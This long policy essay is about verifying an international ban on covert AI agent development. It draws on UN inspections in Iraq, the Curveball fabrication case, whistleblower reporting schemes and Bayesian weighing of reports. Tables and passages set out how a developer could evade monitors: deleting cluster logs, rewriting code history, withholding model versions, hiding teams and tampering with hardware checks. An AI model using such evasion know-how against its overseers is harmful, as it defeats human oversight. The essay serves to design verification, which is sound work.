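Iraq first supplied about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, gave these figures to the Security Council on 27 January 2003, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). He also reported that his inspectors had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or in the presence of an Iraqi official, known as a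 minder.

One interviewee brought a minder to the hotel where the interview was planned (UN News, *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*). An IAEA team flew by helicopter to question someone who then declined to speak alone, so the team went ahead with an official in the room (IAEA (2003)). On 20 January Iraq had promised to encourage its staff to accept private interviews. UNMOVIC asked three people before the promise and again afterwards (IAEA (2003)), but by late January it still hadn't held a private interview.

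The first private interview took place on 6 February and lasted three and a half hours, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003). UNMOVIC had held three by the end of the next day, just before Blix and ElBaradei arrived in Baghdad for talks. All three people had previously refused, and Blix called what they told his staff "informative", according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war. The next people UNMOVIC approached insisted on tape-recording their interviews, which UNMOVIC considered unacceptable (Reuters).

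On 7 March Blix told the Council that 10 of the 38 people his staff had approached had accepted its terms, seven of them in the past week (UN Security Council, *4714th meeting*, 2003). The other three interviews must have been those of early February, so nobody had accepted in the three weeks between. The acceptances came in bursts just before important meetings, so it seems more likely that officials were making the decisions than that the scientists were.

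Blix and ElBaradei both said in March that they would soon request interviews outside Iraq. But the inspectors left on 18 March, the day before the invasion, without holding one. By then UNMOVIC had conducted 14 private interviews out of 54 requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

The IAEA was more willing to accept poor interview conditions. At first its interviewees demanded a minder, and later they agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation and keep the tape. The agency held these interviews and compared the answers with other evidence. It questioned 17 people of its own choosing, only two of them in private and without a tape. It reported that most of the interviews were of significant help (Iraq Inquiry).

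### When the truth sounded like a cover story

Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991. In February 2003 it named 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. Blix (2003), in *Report by Hans Blix*, welcomed the list, but in March he argued that if Iraq could identify the participants in such detail, it must also have records of what they had destroyed. The inference was reasonable, but Iraq had also destroyed many of its documents in 1991, so an honest witness might have had nothing to show the inspectors.

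Some governments already largely believed that Iraq was lying. John Scarlett, a senior British intelligence official, advised that interviews might "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story", according to the Iraq Inquiry. An interviewer who starts from that assumption will tend to treat consistent denials as a sign of good coaching and inconsistent ones as lies. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had admitted in 1995 that its earlier disclosures were "deliberately misleading" (Iraq Inquiry).

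After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. By 2007 UNMOVIC had concluded that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. There were exceptions, and the Survey Group reported that Iraq had never adequately accounted for its VX.

Another exception shows that inspectors could correctly detect a lie and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 2004 Iraqi scientists admitted to the Survey Group that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. They or their government had hidden the location even though the agent no longer existed. An inspector who noticed the deception in 2002 might easily have concluded that Iraq still had the agent.

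Denials told the inspectors so little because a scientist who was too frightened to reveal weapons would give the same answer as one who honestly knew of none. Protecting interviewees therefore also makes honest denials more believable. As an invented example, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has hidden weapons, and ten scientists who would know all say there are none. If each had only a 2 per cent chance of admitting to weapons that existed, because the government could punish their families, the ten denials would reduce the probability of hidden weapons only to 45 per cent. If the scientists and their families were safe abroad and each had a 40 per cent chance of admitting it, the same denials would reduce the probability to less than 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the ten decide independently, which colleagues with the same loyalties or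 coaching would not.

Refusing a private interview was ambiguous too. An innocent scientist might have wanted a minder or a tape so that, if inspectors arrived at a secret military site the following week, he could prove he had not sent them there. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that the regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews", according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). He also warned against assuming that something exists because it is unaccounted for.

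### What made an interview informative

The IAEA's investigation of aluminium tubes is the best example of interviews that worked. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and inspectors had to determine whether it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium or, as it claimed, for copying a conventional rocket. They compared engineers' answers with design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They also investigated why the tolerances for the tubes' dimensions had changed over the years. Engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their first copies worked badly, and successive committees then changed the specifications.

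It would be hard to invent such a dull and complicated history and then forge years of minutes to match it. ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed that the rockets were the best explanation. Most of the agency's interviews had a minder or tape recorder present, so good records can partly make up for a lack of privacy. Privacy matters most when there are no records, as with the weapons Iraq had secretly destroyed.

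Questioning people separately also makes it harder for them to invent a story. The IAEA sometimes spoke to groups at their workplaces, where colleagues could correct one another's memories but could also hear which version to repeat. If an inspector asks three engineers separately which committee changed a measurement and why, they can give the same false answer only if they have rehearsed that detail. Small disagreements are normal among honest people, so identical wording may be a sign of coaching.

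Expertise can mislead interviewers as well as help them. The inspectors had assumed that the Al Hakam plant could not be producing dangerous germs because its safety barriers were so poor. But they were applying the standards of laboratories in developed countries, and Iraq had accepted a greater risk of contamination. An AI inspector from a leading company might dismiss a covert project because its methods looked too crude.

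### Which records could anchor questions to an AI researcher?

Scher notes that AI researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. An inspector could use several kinds of these records to check a tool-only rule.

| Record | Question for a researcher | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for practice tasks bought from outside firms | Which model trained on these tasks? | Build the tasks itself |
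| Logs of jobs on a computing cluster | What was this three-week job for? | Rename or delete the jobs |
| History of changes to the training code | Why did the team start penalising requests for approval? | Rewrite the history |
| Saved versions of a model | Why did it become better at unsupervised work in May? | Withhold some versions |

The invoices are the closest equivalent to Iraq's growth media. A company that claims to make a simple question-answering tool would struggle to explain why it had bought thousands of simulated offices, and the supplier would also have a copy of the invoice. UNMOVIC found that a government can destroy, hide or forge its own documents, and that inspectors may have to rely on those held by suppliers and banks abroad. Digital logs are even easier to alter, so the verifier should collect copies regularly instead of waiting until it suspects something.

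An inspector who has the log of a three-week job should ask an engineer what the team was working on that month before showing the log. An engineer who sees the log first can invent an explanation that fits it.

### Trade secrets in the interview room

Companies would often object that answering an inspector's question would reveal a trade secret. If an inspector asked how a developer scores its model's attempts at a task, the answer could show that the developer is training an agent, but it could also reveal what makes a lawful coding tool better than its rivals. The company would raise the same objection in both cases, so the inspector would learn very little from the objection alone.

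The inspector could ask a narrower question, such as whether the model is ever penalized for requesting a person's approval. A yes or no would reveal little of commercial value, and automated code review could check the answer. Refusing to answer this would be more suspicious than refusing a broader question. Agreeing on the scope of questions in advance, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would prevent many of these arguments, but it would also tell a cheating developer what to rehearse.

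The lawyer's presence is also a problem, because a company lawyer can act as a minder. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. That could be reasonable when the suspect is a private company, but if the government runs the covert programme, its oversight would bring back the conditions that Resolution 1441 was meant to end. An independent lawyer chosen by the researcher could protect against bullying without reporting to the employer.

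### Remembering experiments

An experiment is harder to remember accurately than a piece of equipment. A fermenter has a size, a supplier and a place on the factory floor, and the technicians who used it every day will probably remember it for years. An AI researcher may run hundreds of similar experiments in a few months, most of them failures that differ by one or two settings. The chips that ran one experiment will be running something else an hour later, and they look the same whatever they are running.

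Honest AI researchers will therefore contradict their own logs and one another. Inspectors should expect them to forget settings and dates, and should pay more attention to contradictions about a project's purpose, who led it and what happened to the finished model. Otherwise they may repeat what happened in Iraq, which had destroyed its papers and reconstructed some figures from memory, guesswork and calculation. The inspectors doubted those figures because they wanted more precision. An air force document recorded that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but Iraq had declared 19,500. Blix told the Council that he had to treat the difference, about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, as unaccounted for.

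A developer that had built an agent before a tool-only rule took effect could, like Iraq, have trouble proving that it had destroyed what was now banned. Its engineers might truthfully say that they had deleted the model, but someone could have kept a copy on a few disks. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs of one type, and excavations accounted for 128 of them, which supported part of its story. A deleted model leaves no comparable remains, so the verifier should supervise the deletion and question the engineers soon afterwards about where any copies had been.

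### What an ordinary treaty would allow

Resolution 1441 was an order to a defeated country under threat of war. States that join an AI agreement voluntarily would probably accept something closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview facility staff. Representatives of the inspected state attend these interviews and may object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists on the question, the inspectors submit it to the government in writing. They can record a refusal in their report.

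This procedure suits a chemical company that has nothing to hide and wants to protect its recipes. It would be much weaker against a covert agent programme, because a minder would have the right to be present and officials could replace an engineer's spontaneous answer with a prepared one. Negotiators could improve it by letting inspectors choose the interviewees and speak to each one alone. If private interviews were routine for everyone in certain jobs, accepting one would not mark anyone as an informer.

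### Could a lie detector help?

A reliable lie detector would solve much of the problem, but the polygraph is not reliable. It records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and a frightened honest person may react as strongly as a liar. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph examinations of all their staff. In a 2003 review of the evidence, the US National Research Council concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly, but that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for general employee screening.

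Screening is difficult because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI researchers are hiding a covert project, and that a test catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 15 per cent of honest people. It would flag 8 of the guilty and about 149 of the innocent, so only one flagged researcher in 20 would be lying. The two guilty researchers who passed might then face less scrutiny. Anyone who sincerely believed a cover story would also pass, because the test can at best show whether people believe what they are saying.

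Scher recommends research into better lie detection and argues that even a weak signal could help by prompting further investigation. That is reasonable if investigating means checking a flagged researcher's logs and purchases. But giving the results to the researcher's own government would be dangerous, because the government could use a failed test as an excuse to punish someone who had told the inspectors the truth.

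## How would a reporting programme under an AI agreement work?

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for making private contact with the verifier a routine part of certain jobs. The plan needs the inspected party's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues think governments might agree because they could see a formal reporting programme as legitimate, unlike spying.

### A visit that everyone makes

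The inspected party first lists the employees whose work is relevant, such as the engineers on its AI projects. It might leave out people who know too much or send impostors in their place. The verifier would compare the names with published papers and social media, test whether the people sent know what their jobs require, and check that the number of people in each role is roughly normal. People on the list may also know that a colleague is missing or that someone is an impostor, and could report this.

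Everyone on the list then regularly visits a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps a small office near the company. Meeting in person protects against surveillance. Encryption and Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, can protect a message as it crosses the internet, but not a sender whose computer has spyware or whose desk is in view of a camera.

The agreement requires the visits, so a company that kept an engineer away would be breaking it, and an engineer who went would not look disloyal. All visits also last the same length of time. If most people came out after 20 minutes and one stayed for two hours, the company would know whom to question. The fixed length must therefore be long enough for a complicated report, even though most visitors will have nothing to say.

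To get around compartmentalization, the employee uses the visit to check the company's declarations against her own work. The declarations may include information the company won't want the verifier to read, such as training code and how it divides computing power between projects. The employee also needs to read them without her employer seeing what she looks at.

Baker and colleagues suggest a low-tech solution in which an employee reads the company's declarations on an ordinary computer. A representative of the company and a representative of the verifier supervise her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. This lets the company be sure that nobody copies its secrets, and lets the verifier be sure that she really reads the files. The verifier may take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files. It can compare hashes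 to check that the company showed her the same declarations that it made elsewhere. The company's representative could still watch her face, so she would need time alone with the verifier afterwards.

The last safeguard protects the company from the verifier, which might use the visits to collect trade secrets. Both sides agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask and what employees may disclose. An engineer could describe a suspected violation in general terms and explain how to investigate it, but she could not hand over models, data or code except through a technology that keeps them confidential. If the verifier pressed her for secrets, she could tell her employer.

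The programme would be practical for an AI developer of ordinary size. If 400 people each made two half-hour visits a year, one room handling 14 visits a day would be in use about 57 days a year. A company with 100,000 employees, roughly the size of TSMC, would need about 60 rooms in use all year. Baker and colleagues therefore propose limiting visits at such companies mainly to the most relevant staff. They suggest that employees who aren't closely watched could use Tor instead.

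### Anonymous tips and signed statements

Other proposals would add ways to report between visits. Scher recommends anonymous channels, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the international body to maintain channels that people can use anonymously. Each country would also set up its own channels and connect them to the international system. Revealing a reporter's identity without authorisation would violate the agreement.

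Rotblat would have disregarded anonymous reports because he feared hoaxes. An online form open to anyone has that weakness, since the verifier can't tell whether the sender is an engineer or a rival company. The visits mostly avoid it, because the verifier knows who each visitor is and has checked that she works on the project. Her employer still doesn't know which visitor made a report.

Rotblat's rule would therefore do little harm to the visits, but it would silence people who can't use them or don't trust them. These include staff the company left off the list, suppliers, and employees who fear the verifier will leak their names. That fear would be reasonable under the draft agreement, which gives the United States and China every report unfiltered. The verifier should accept anonymous reports as a reason to look further. A two-way mailbox, like the one the EU's AI Office already runs,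 would let the verifier ask the sender questions.

Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations regularly submit statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned, signed by several employees, for example at least five from different divisions. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's financial reports and can face criminal penalties for false statements. A similar penalty would give employees a reason to ask questions before signing and make it harder for them to claim later that they had merely kept quiet.

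Scher calls these statements cheap but "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". If the company chooses the five, it can pick people who know nothing and will sign honestly. The statements would be more useful if the verifier drew the names at random. With 25 conspirators among 400 staff, a random draw of five would include at least one conspirator about 28 per cent of the time. Over 12 quarterly draws, the chance that at least one would have to sign or refuse rises to about 98 per cent. Most might lie, but a refusal would give the verifier a reason to investigate.

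The draft agreement would go further and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Scher cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor could notice changes that a visiting auditor would miss. But staff might avoid talking to the auditor in the office, because colleagues would see who did.

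A credible report could lead to a surprise inspection under the draft agreement. Once the governing council approved the inspection, the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That might be fast enough to find a hidden data centre, since it is hard to remove thousands of chips unnoticed in a day. But deleting the records of a forbidden training run could take minutes, so a report about a declared data centre would need a faster response, such as copying its logs immediately.

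### What the inspected party can still do

In an Oxford-led report, Harack and colleagues consider a similar scheme, in which people who are certain to have relevant knowledge regularly travel, each separately, to a neutral building. They think it might work, but that a government could defeat it by keeping the secret from everyone in the programme, making sure that those who do know are loyal, or privately threatening them or their families. The government might convince them that it would find out who had spoken, or that it would punish every possible suspect.

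The verifier can't rule out any of these. A company can show inspectors what a particular team does, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. A government can publish its rules on hiring and security and still apply secret loyalty tests. Using AI to monitor every key employee would not solve the problem, because the verifier would still need proof that it was monitoring everyone who could break the agreement. The monitoring system would also be a very valuable target for foreign spies.

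Openness could also endanger the inspected state, since even the home addresses of people in sensitive jobs may be useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues cite research arguing that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly to keep them from learning about the security apparatus that protected his regime. A military that was obeying the agreement could have similar reasons to refuse a reporting programme.

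To reduce what a visit might reveal, Harack and colleagues consider a theoretical extreme in which each visitor communicates a single bit of information, for example by answering yes or no to the question "Do you know of a violation?" The system would combine many answers before giving the result to both the verifier and the inspected party. Harack and colleagues also suggest letting a large group use a digital system over many days and releasing anonymised results only at the end, so that nobody could link an answer to a particular visit.

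This would protect military secrets and conceal the reporter's identity, but inspectors could not work out from a total of one "yes" which building to enter or which records to copy. The inspected party would also learn that someone had reported. It could then search for that person, destroy evidence or threaten everyone before the next round.

Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for regulating militaries or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, though they have similar doubts about hand-picked staff. The two reports disagree mainly about how useful a programme would be if a determined government might be able to cheat, and less about whether one could.

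### A company with 400 technical staff

A company might declare 400 technical staff and say they all work on permitted coding tools while a team of 25 secretly trains an agent. Whether a reporting programme detects the team depends heavily on where the company puts it.

| Where the 25 are | Who visits | What visitors could notice |
|---|---|---|
| On the staff list under a false project name, using the company's computing cluster | All 400, including the team | The team knows everything; staff who run the cluster see jobs that don't fit the declared project |
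| Off the list, but still using the cluster | 400 other people | Cluster staff see jobs from an undeclared team; former colleagues may know where the 25 went |
| Off the list, in another building with its own chips | 400 other people | Perhaps that some colleagues have left |

If the team is on the list, each of its 25 members has a private opportunity twice a year to report the project. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report during a three-year project is 53 per cent. But the company chose these people carefully, so their yearly chance may be lower. At 0.1 per cent each, the chance of a report falls to 7 per cent.

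The people who run the cluster may be more useful to the verifier. The company has to account for the secret team's computing power. If it adds this to the coding assistant's declared total, engineers on the assistant may notice that the figure is too high. If it instead invents a "reliability testing" project staffed only by the 25, those engineers will see nothing wrong, but the cluster staff may notice training jobs that don't look like tests.

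If 15 cluster staff each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of spotting and reporting the mismatch, the chance of at least one report in three years is 90 per cent. The company hired them to keep machines running, not for their loyalty to a secret project. Telling the verifier that a figure looks wrong should also take less courage than accusing an employer of a crime.

The company could respond by letting only three trusted people manage the secret team's part of the cluster, which would reduce the chance of a report from ordinary cluster staff to 37 per cent. If the government was behind the project and had frightened all 15 cluster staff, so that each had only a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of reporting, the chance of a report would be about 4 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Harack and colleagues' objections are so serious, because the same visits could be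 very effective in an ordinary company and nearly useless in one where staff are frightened.

Taking the 25 off the list would remove the best-informed witnesses. The verifier's check on staff numbers probably wouldn't detect this, because 25 people are only 6 per cent of the true total of 425. Checking names would work better. If several engineers with published work on agents had supposedly resigned but had no new jobs, the verifier could ask former colleagues about them. The draft agreement also provides for monitoring the employment of researchers who used to work in restricted fields, much as Rotblat wanted scientists to keep a register of specialists. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for the verifier to follow many of them.

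The scheme fails almost completely if the team works elsewhere with its own chips, especially if its members never worked for the company. Even if all 400 visitors told the truth, the verifier would learn only that this company's declared work appeared to be lawful, and it would be a serious mistake to treat that as evidence about the whole country. If the team worked in a military laboratory, its members probably wouldn't be on any list.

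The yes-or-no system would do worse than the visits in every version of this case. Suppose one in 200 innocent employees wrongly answers "yes" because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. An honest company with 400 visitors would get about two false "yes" answers per round, and five or more in about one round in 20. If two members of a secret team truthfully answered "yes", the total would typically be about four, which the verifier could easily attribute to chance.

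A slightly longer answer would be much more useful. If the company had 16 declared projects, four more bits would let the visitor identify the one they suspected, and it would be hard to dismiss several people naming the same small project. But only a few people might know enough to name it, so the company would have a shorter list of suspects if it saw the result. The verifier could keep the project's name secret and inspect several projects at once to hide which one had been reported.

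### Human witnesses to technical cheating

Harack and colleagues would rather rely mainly on monitoring hardware. They argue that counting every advanced chip is much easier than counting everyone who might know a secret. Baker and colleagues also want technical checks, such as devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure their power use. But cheating these checks also requires people, who could report it, so a reporting programme could be worth having even if nobody working on the agent ever used it.

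The company's 25 conspirators might need help to disguise their training as permitted work or to tamper with the monitoring devices. If this took ten more people, each with the same 1 per cent yearly chance of reporting, the chance of a report from the conspirators over three years would rise from 53 to 65 per cent. A report would be even more likely if the company had to bring in outside specialists, because it would know less about their loyalties. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could identify most leading hardware security researchers and offer them opportunities to report, whether or not they work for an AI developer.

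Secretly changing the chips might involve many more people. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees of a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design. The software requires approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and the finished chips are tested for anomalies. Some of these employees might live in another country, beyond the reach of the government that wanted the change.

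Technical checks can strengthen human reporting in return. Harack and colleagues note that verified computer systems could show with high certainty that particular employees had seen particular information at a particular time. In the company's case, the verifier could use this to confirm that the cluster staff had seen the real job records before their visits. The company would then find it harder to keep the staff ignorant, though it could still threaten them.

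Harack and colleagues calculate that a violator with a 20 per cent chance of defeating one check and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another has a 1 per cent chance of defeating both. This assumes that the checks fail independently. Hardware monitoring and human reporting might not, because a government with enough loyal specialists to defeat the devices would also have people it could trust not to report the violation.

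## How can true reports be told from false ones?

The verifier has to decide whether to believe each report it receives. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Western governments relied on an informant who had made up his story. They gave little weight to a senior defector who had said, largely correctly, that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were gone.

### Curveball

The informant, code-named Curveball, was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum (Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*). He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. His main claims, according to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a report by a US presidential commission, were that the programme had begun in 1995 to evade UN inspectors, that one unit had been producing germs since 1997, and that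 he had witnessed a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

American officials could not question him directly. The BND interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND said that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to test whether he had ever had contact with a germ weapon. The test was inconclusive, but the visitor found that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English.

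Officials still disagree about what Curveball claimed. *CURVEBALL* (2005), a memo by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, says he described himself as a project manager who helped design the laboratories. But BND officials told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The BND had its own reputation to protect, but translators had put his English and Arabic into German and then back into English, which could plausibly have distorted his claims somewhat.

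Several people noticed problems with Curveball before the war.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American visitor suspected a drinking problem | CIA analysts heard informally; supervisors received an email the day before the story went to the UN |
| Early 2001 | The BND called him "out of control" and could not find him | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies |
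| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the laboratories' supposed route | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | Analysts still trusted his technical detail |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND official privately said he might be a fabricator, according to a CIA division chief | The BND official later denied using the word |
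| January 2003 | A CIA station reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | The claims stayed in the speech to the UN |

Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA's director and deputy director later said that nobody had warned them about Curveball. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached the deputy director, but found that they had become milder as they were written down and passed up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

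Each office also assumed that another had checked Curveball's story. DIA officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether he was credible. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically possible, but not whether he had been there. The CIA division chief who heard the BND's private doubts thought they were "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the story.

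After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995 and that he had been outside Iraq when the supposed accident happened. The people he had named as the laboratories' designers did not know who he was. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

### How one source came to look like several

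In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies published a joint estimate that attributed its claim about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had mentioned the laboratories, but each had provided only one report, while Curveball had provided about 100. One of the three later contradicted his own account, and the DIA had already issued a notice that another was a fabricator. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports from one source could look like growing confirmation.

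Some of the technical confirmation was also worthless. An internal CIA memo of December 2002 said Curveball could be trusted partly because American contractors had replicated his design and it worked. Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, investigated and concluded that nobody had built anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), there were apparently only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a verifier produced an agent by following an informant's instructions, that would show that the method worked, but not that the accused company had used it.

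### The Iraqi National Congress

The known fabricator was an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress (INC) had introduced to the DIA. The INC was an exile group, led by Ahmad Chalabi, that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the INC's informants in *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006). *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) summarises that report source by source.

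The major passed a polygraph test in early 2002, although a foreign service had already found him unreliable. The DIA issued its fabrication notice in May but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realise that it used the major's information.

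The estimate also included a second INC defector's account of a new nuclear facility. According to Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, the CIA and the DIA later came to believe he had never visited the facility. Some officials suspected that someone else had given him the details.

Other INC sources were useful. One carefully separated what he knew from what he guessed, and investigators confirmed much of his account of Iraqi military sites after the invasion. But DIA analysts added their own speculation about weapons of mass destruction, which then circulated as if he had said it. Another man claimed to be a nuclear engineer but could not discuss advanced physics. When questions became difficult, he kept going to the bathroom and came back remembering more. His interviewers dismissed him immediately.

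The committee's members disagreed about the INC's influence. Its senior Democrat, Rockefeller (2006), said in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* that the committee had concluded that the INC tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors. Five Republicans dissented, arguing that this information had played little role in the estimates (*C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*). Both can be true, since the INC could have tried to influence policy without much affecting the estimates. The presidential commission also found that the INC's effect on the estimates was negligible, and that Curveball had no connection with the INC. However, the major's report made Curveball's story look better supported than it was.

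### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995 (Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). Two weeks later he spent about three hours with Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspectors, and two colleagues. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he identified the site where engineers had really developed centrifuges to enrich uranium, and described work on the nerve agent VX. He also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints and hidden two launchers.

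Kamel also said that the weapons themselves no longer existed. He told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that Saddam had ordered Kamel himself to destroy the biological ones, so Kamel was unusually well placed to know.

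Kamel's revelations had a great effect, but mostly by increasing suspicion of Iraq. Tim Dowse, a British intelligence official, told the Iraq Inquiry that there was some doubt whether Kamel could know as much about the chemical weapons as about the biological programme. Dowse added that Kamel had exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top, which "very much coloured our approach thereafter". Newsweek reported in 2003 that the inspectors had kept quiet about his statement that the weapons had been destroyed so that they could bluff Saddam into revealing more. According to Democracy Now!, the CIA called the report false.

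Analysts had good reasons to be cautious about Kamel. He had helped run the deception he was describing, he contradicted himself about when the destruction happened, and he could not know what Iraq might build after he left. But the 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile relied partly on old materials that Iraq had never accounted for, and his statement was directly relevant to those. Analysts could have given it some weight without accepting it as proof. Nobody could question him again, because he returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days.

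Curveball told analysts what they already suspected, while Kamel contradicted their suspicions by saying the weapons were gone. A verifier that suspects a particular country should therefore test reports that confirm its suspicions as rigorously as those that don't.

### Why people invent reports

People may invent or exaggerate a report about a secret AI agent project for several reasons:

- Money: an engineer might describe a permitted project as a forbidden one to claim an award.
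- Asylum: an applicant with something valuable to offer may expect better treatment. The CIA suspected this of Curveball, who became less helpful after Germany gave him the right to stay.
- Politics: exiles may want to harm their government, and a campaigner against AI may want to harm a company. Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former INC member, said that the group had exaggerated defectors' accounts to draw the United States into war (The Daily Star's *Defectors' reports on WMD embellished* (2004)).
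- Revenge: a dismissed researcher might accuse a former manager. Zubaidi had himself broken with the INC, so his accusation needs checking too.
- Pleasing the interviewer: a nervous source may agree with whatever the interviewer seems to expect.

The last of these can happen without any intent to deceive. When Kamel said that Iraq had put germs in "very few" missile warheads, Ekéus asked, "25?" and Kamel said yes. The number was right, but Kamel's answer was poor evidence for it because Ekéus had suggested the number first. Likewise, an inspector should ask how long an AI model works without supervision, rather than whether it works for three days.

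A source with a motive to lie may still tell the truth. Pasechnik, the Soviet defector, wanted asylum, and what he reported was true. Motives can also be hard to establish. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam. That may be true, or he may have preferred that explanation to admitting that he lied for a residence permit.

### How much is one report worth?

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a company is hiding an agent programme. The verifier then receives a report of a kind that is ten times likelier to arrive if the programme exists than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

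odds after the report = odds before × 10

Suppose 20 of 1,000 similar companies have a hidden programme. If half of those 20 produce such a report, and so do 5 per cent of the 980 innocent companies, the verifier receives 10 true reports and 49 false ones. A report therefore raises the probability that a company has a hidden programme from 2 per cent to 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance of a hidden programme |
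|---|---|
| No report | 2% |
| One report | 17% |
| The same person repeats it | 17% |
| A second, independent report | 67% |
| A third, independent report | 95% |

The danger is that an analyst will treat repeated reports as independent. An analyst who took three reports from one engineer for reports from three engineers would be 95 per cent sure that the programme existed when the evidence justified only 17 per cent. A colleague who has heard the first engineer's story and finds it convincing adds some evidence, but less than a separate witness would. If the colleague's report were only twice as likely when the programme existed as when it did not, the chance that it existed would rise from 17 to 29 per cent.

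Evidence against a report should also count. When searches for Curveball's laboratories found nothing, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Good hiding might explain the failed searches, but the analysts should still have become less confident, because a search is more likely to fail when there is nothing to find.

How the verifier should respond to a 17 per cent chance of a secret programme depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If missing a real programme would do 20 times as much harm as inspecting an innocent company, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a programme is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, so one good report is enough. A public accusation needs much stronger evidence. If accusing an innocent company would do nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one, the verifier should wait until it is 90 per cent sure. Two independent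 reports would not be enough, since a third of the accusations based on them would be false. Usually the best use of a report is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the person who made it, such as an undeclared cluster of chips.

This works politically only if an inspection is not treated as an accusation. At 17 per cent, about five out of six inspections would find nothing, so the verifier should carry out enough routine and random inspections that nobody is embarrassed when one finds nothing.

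### Five tests of a report

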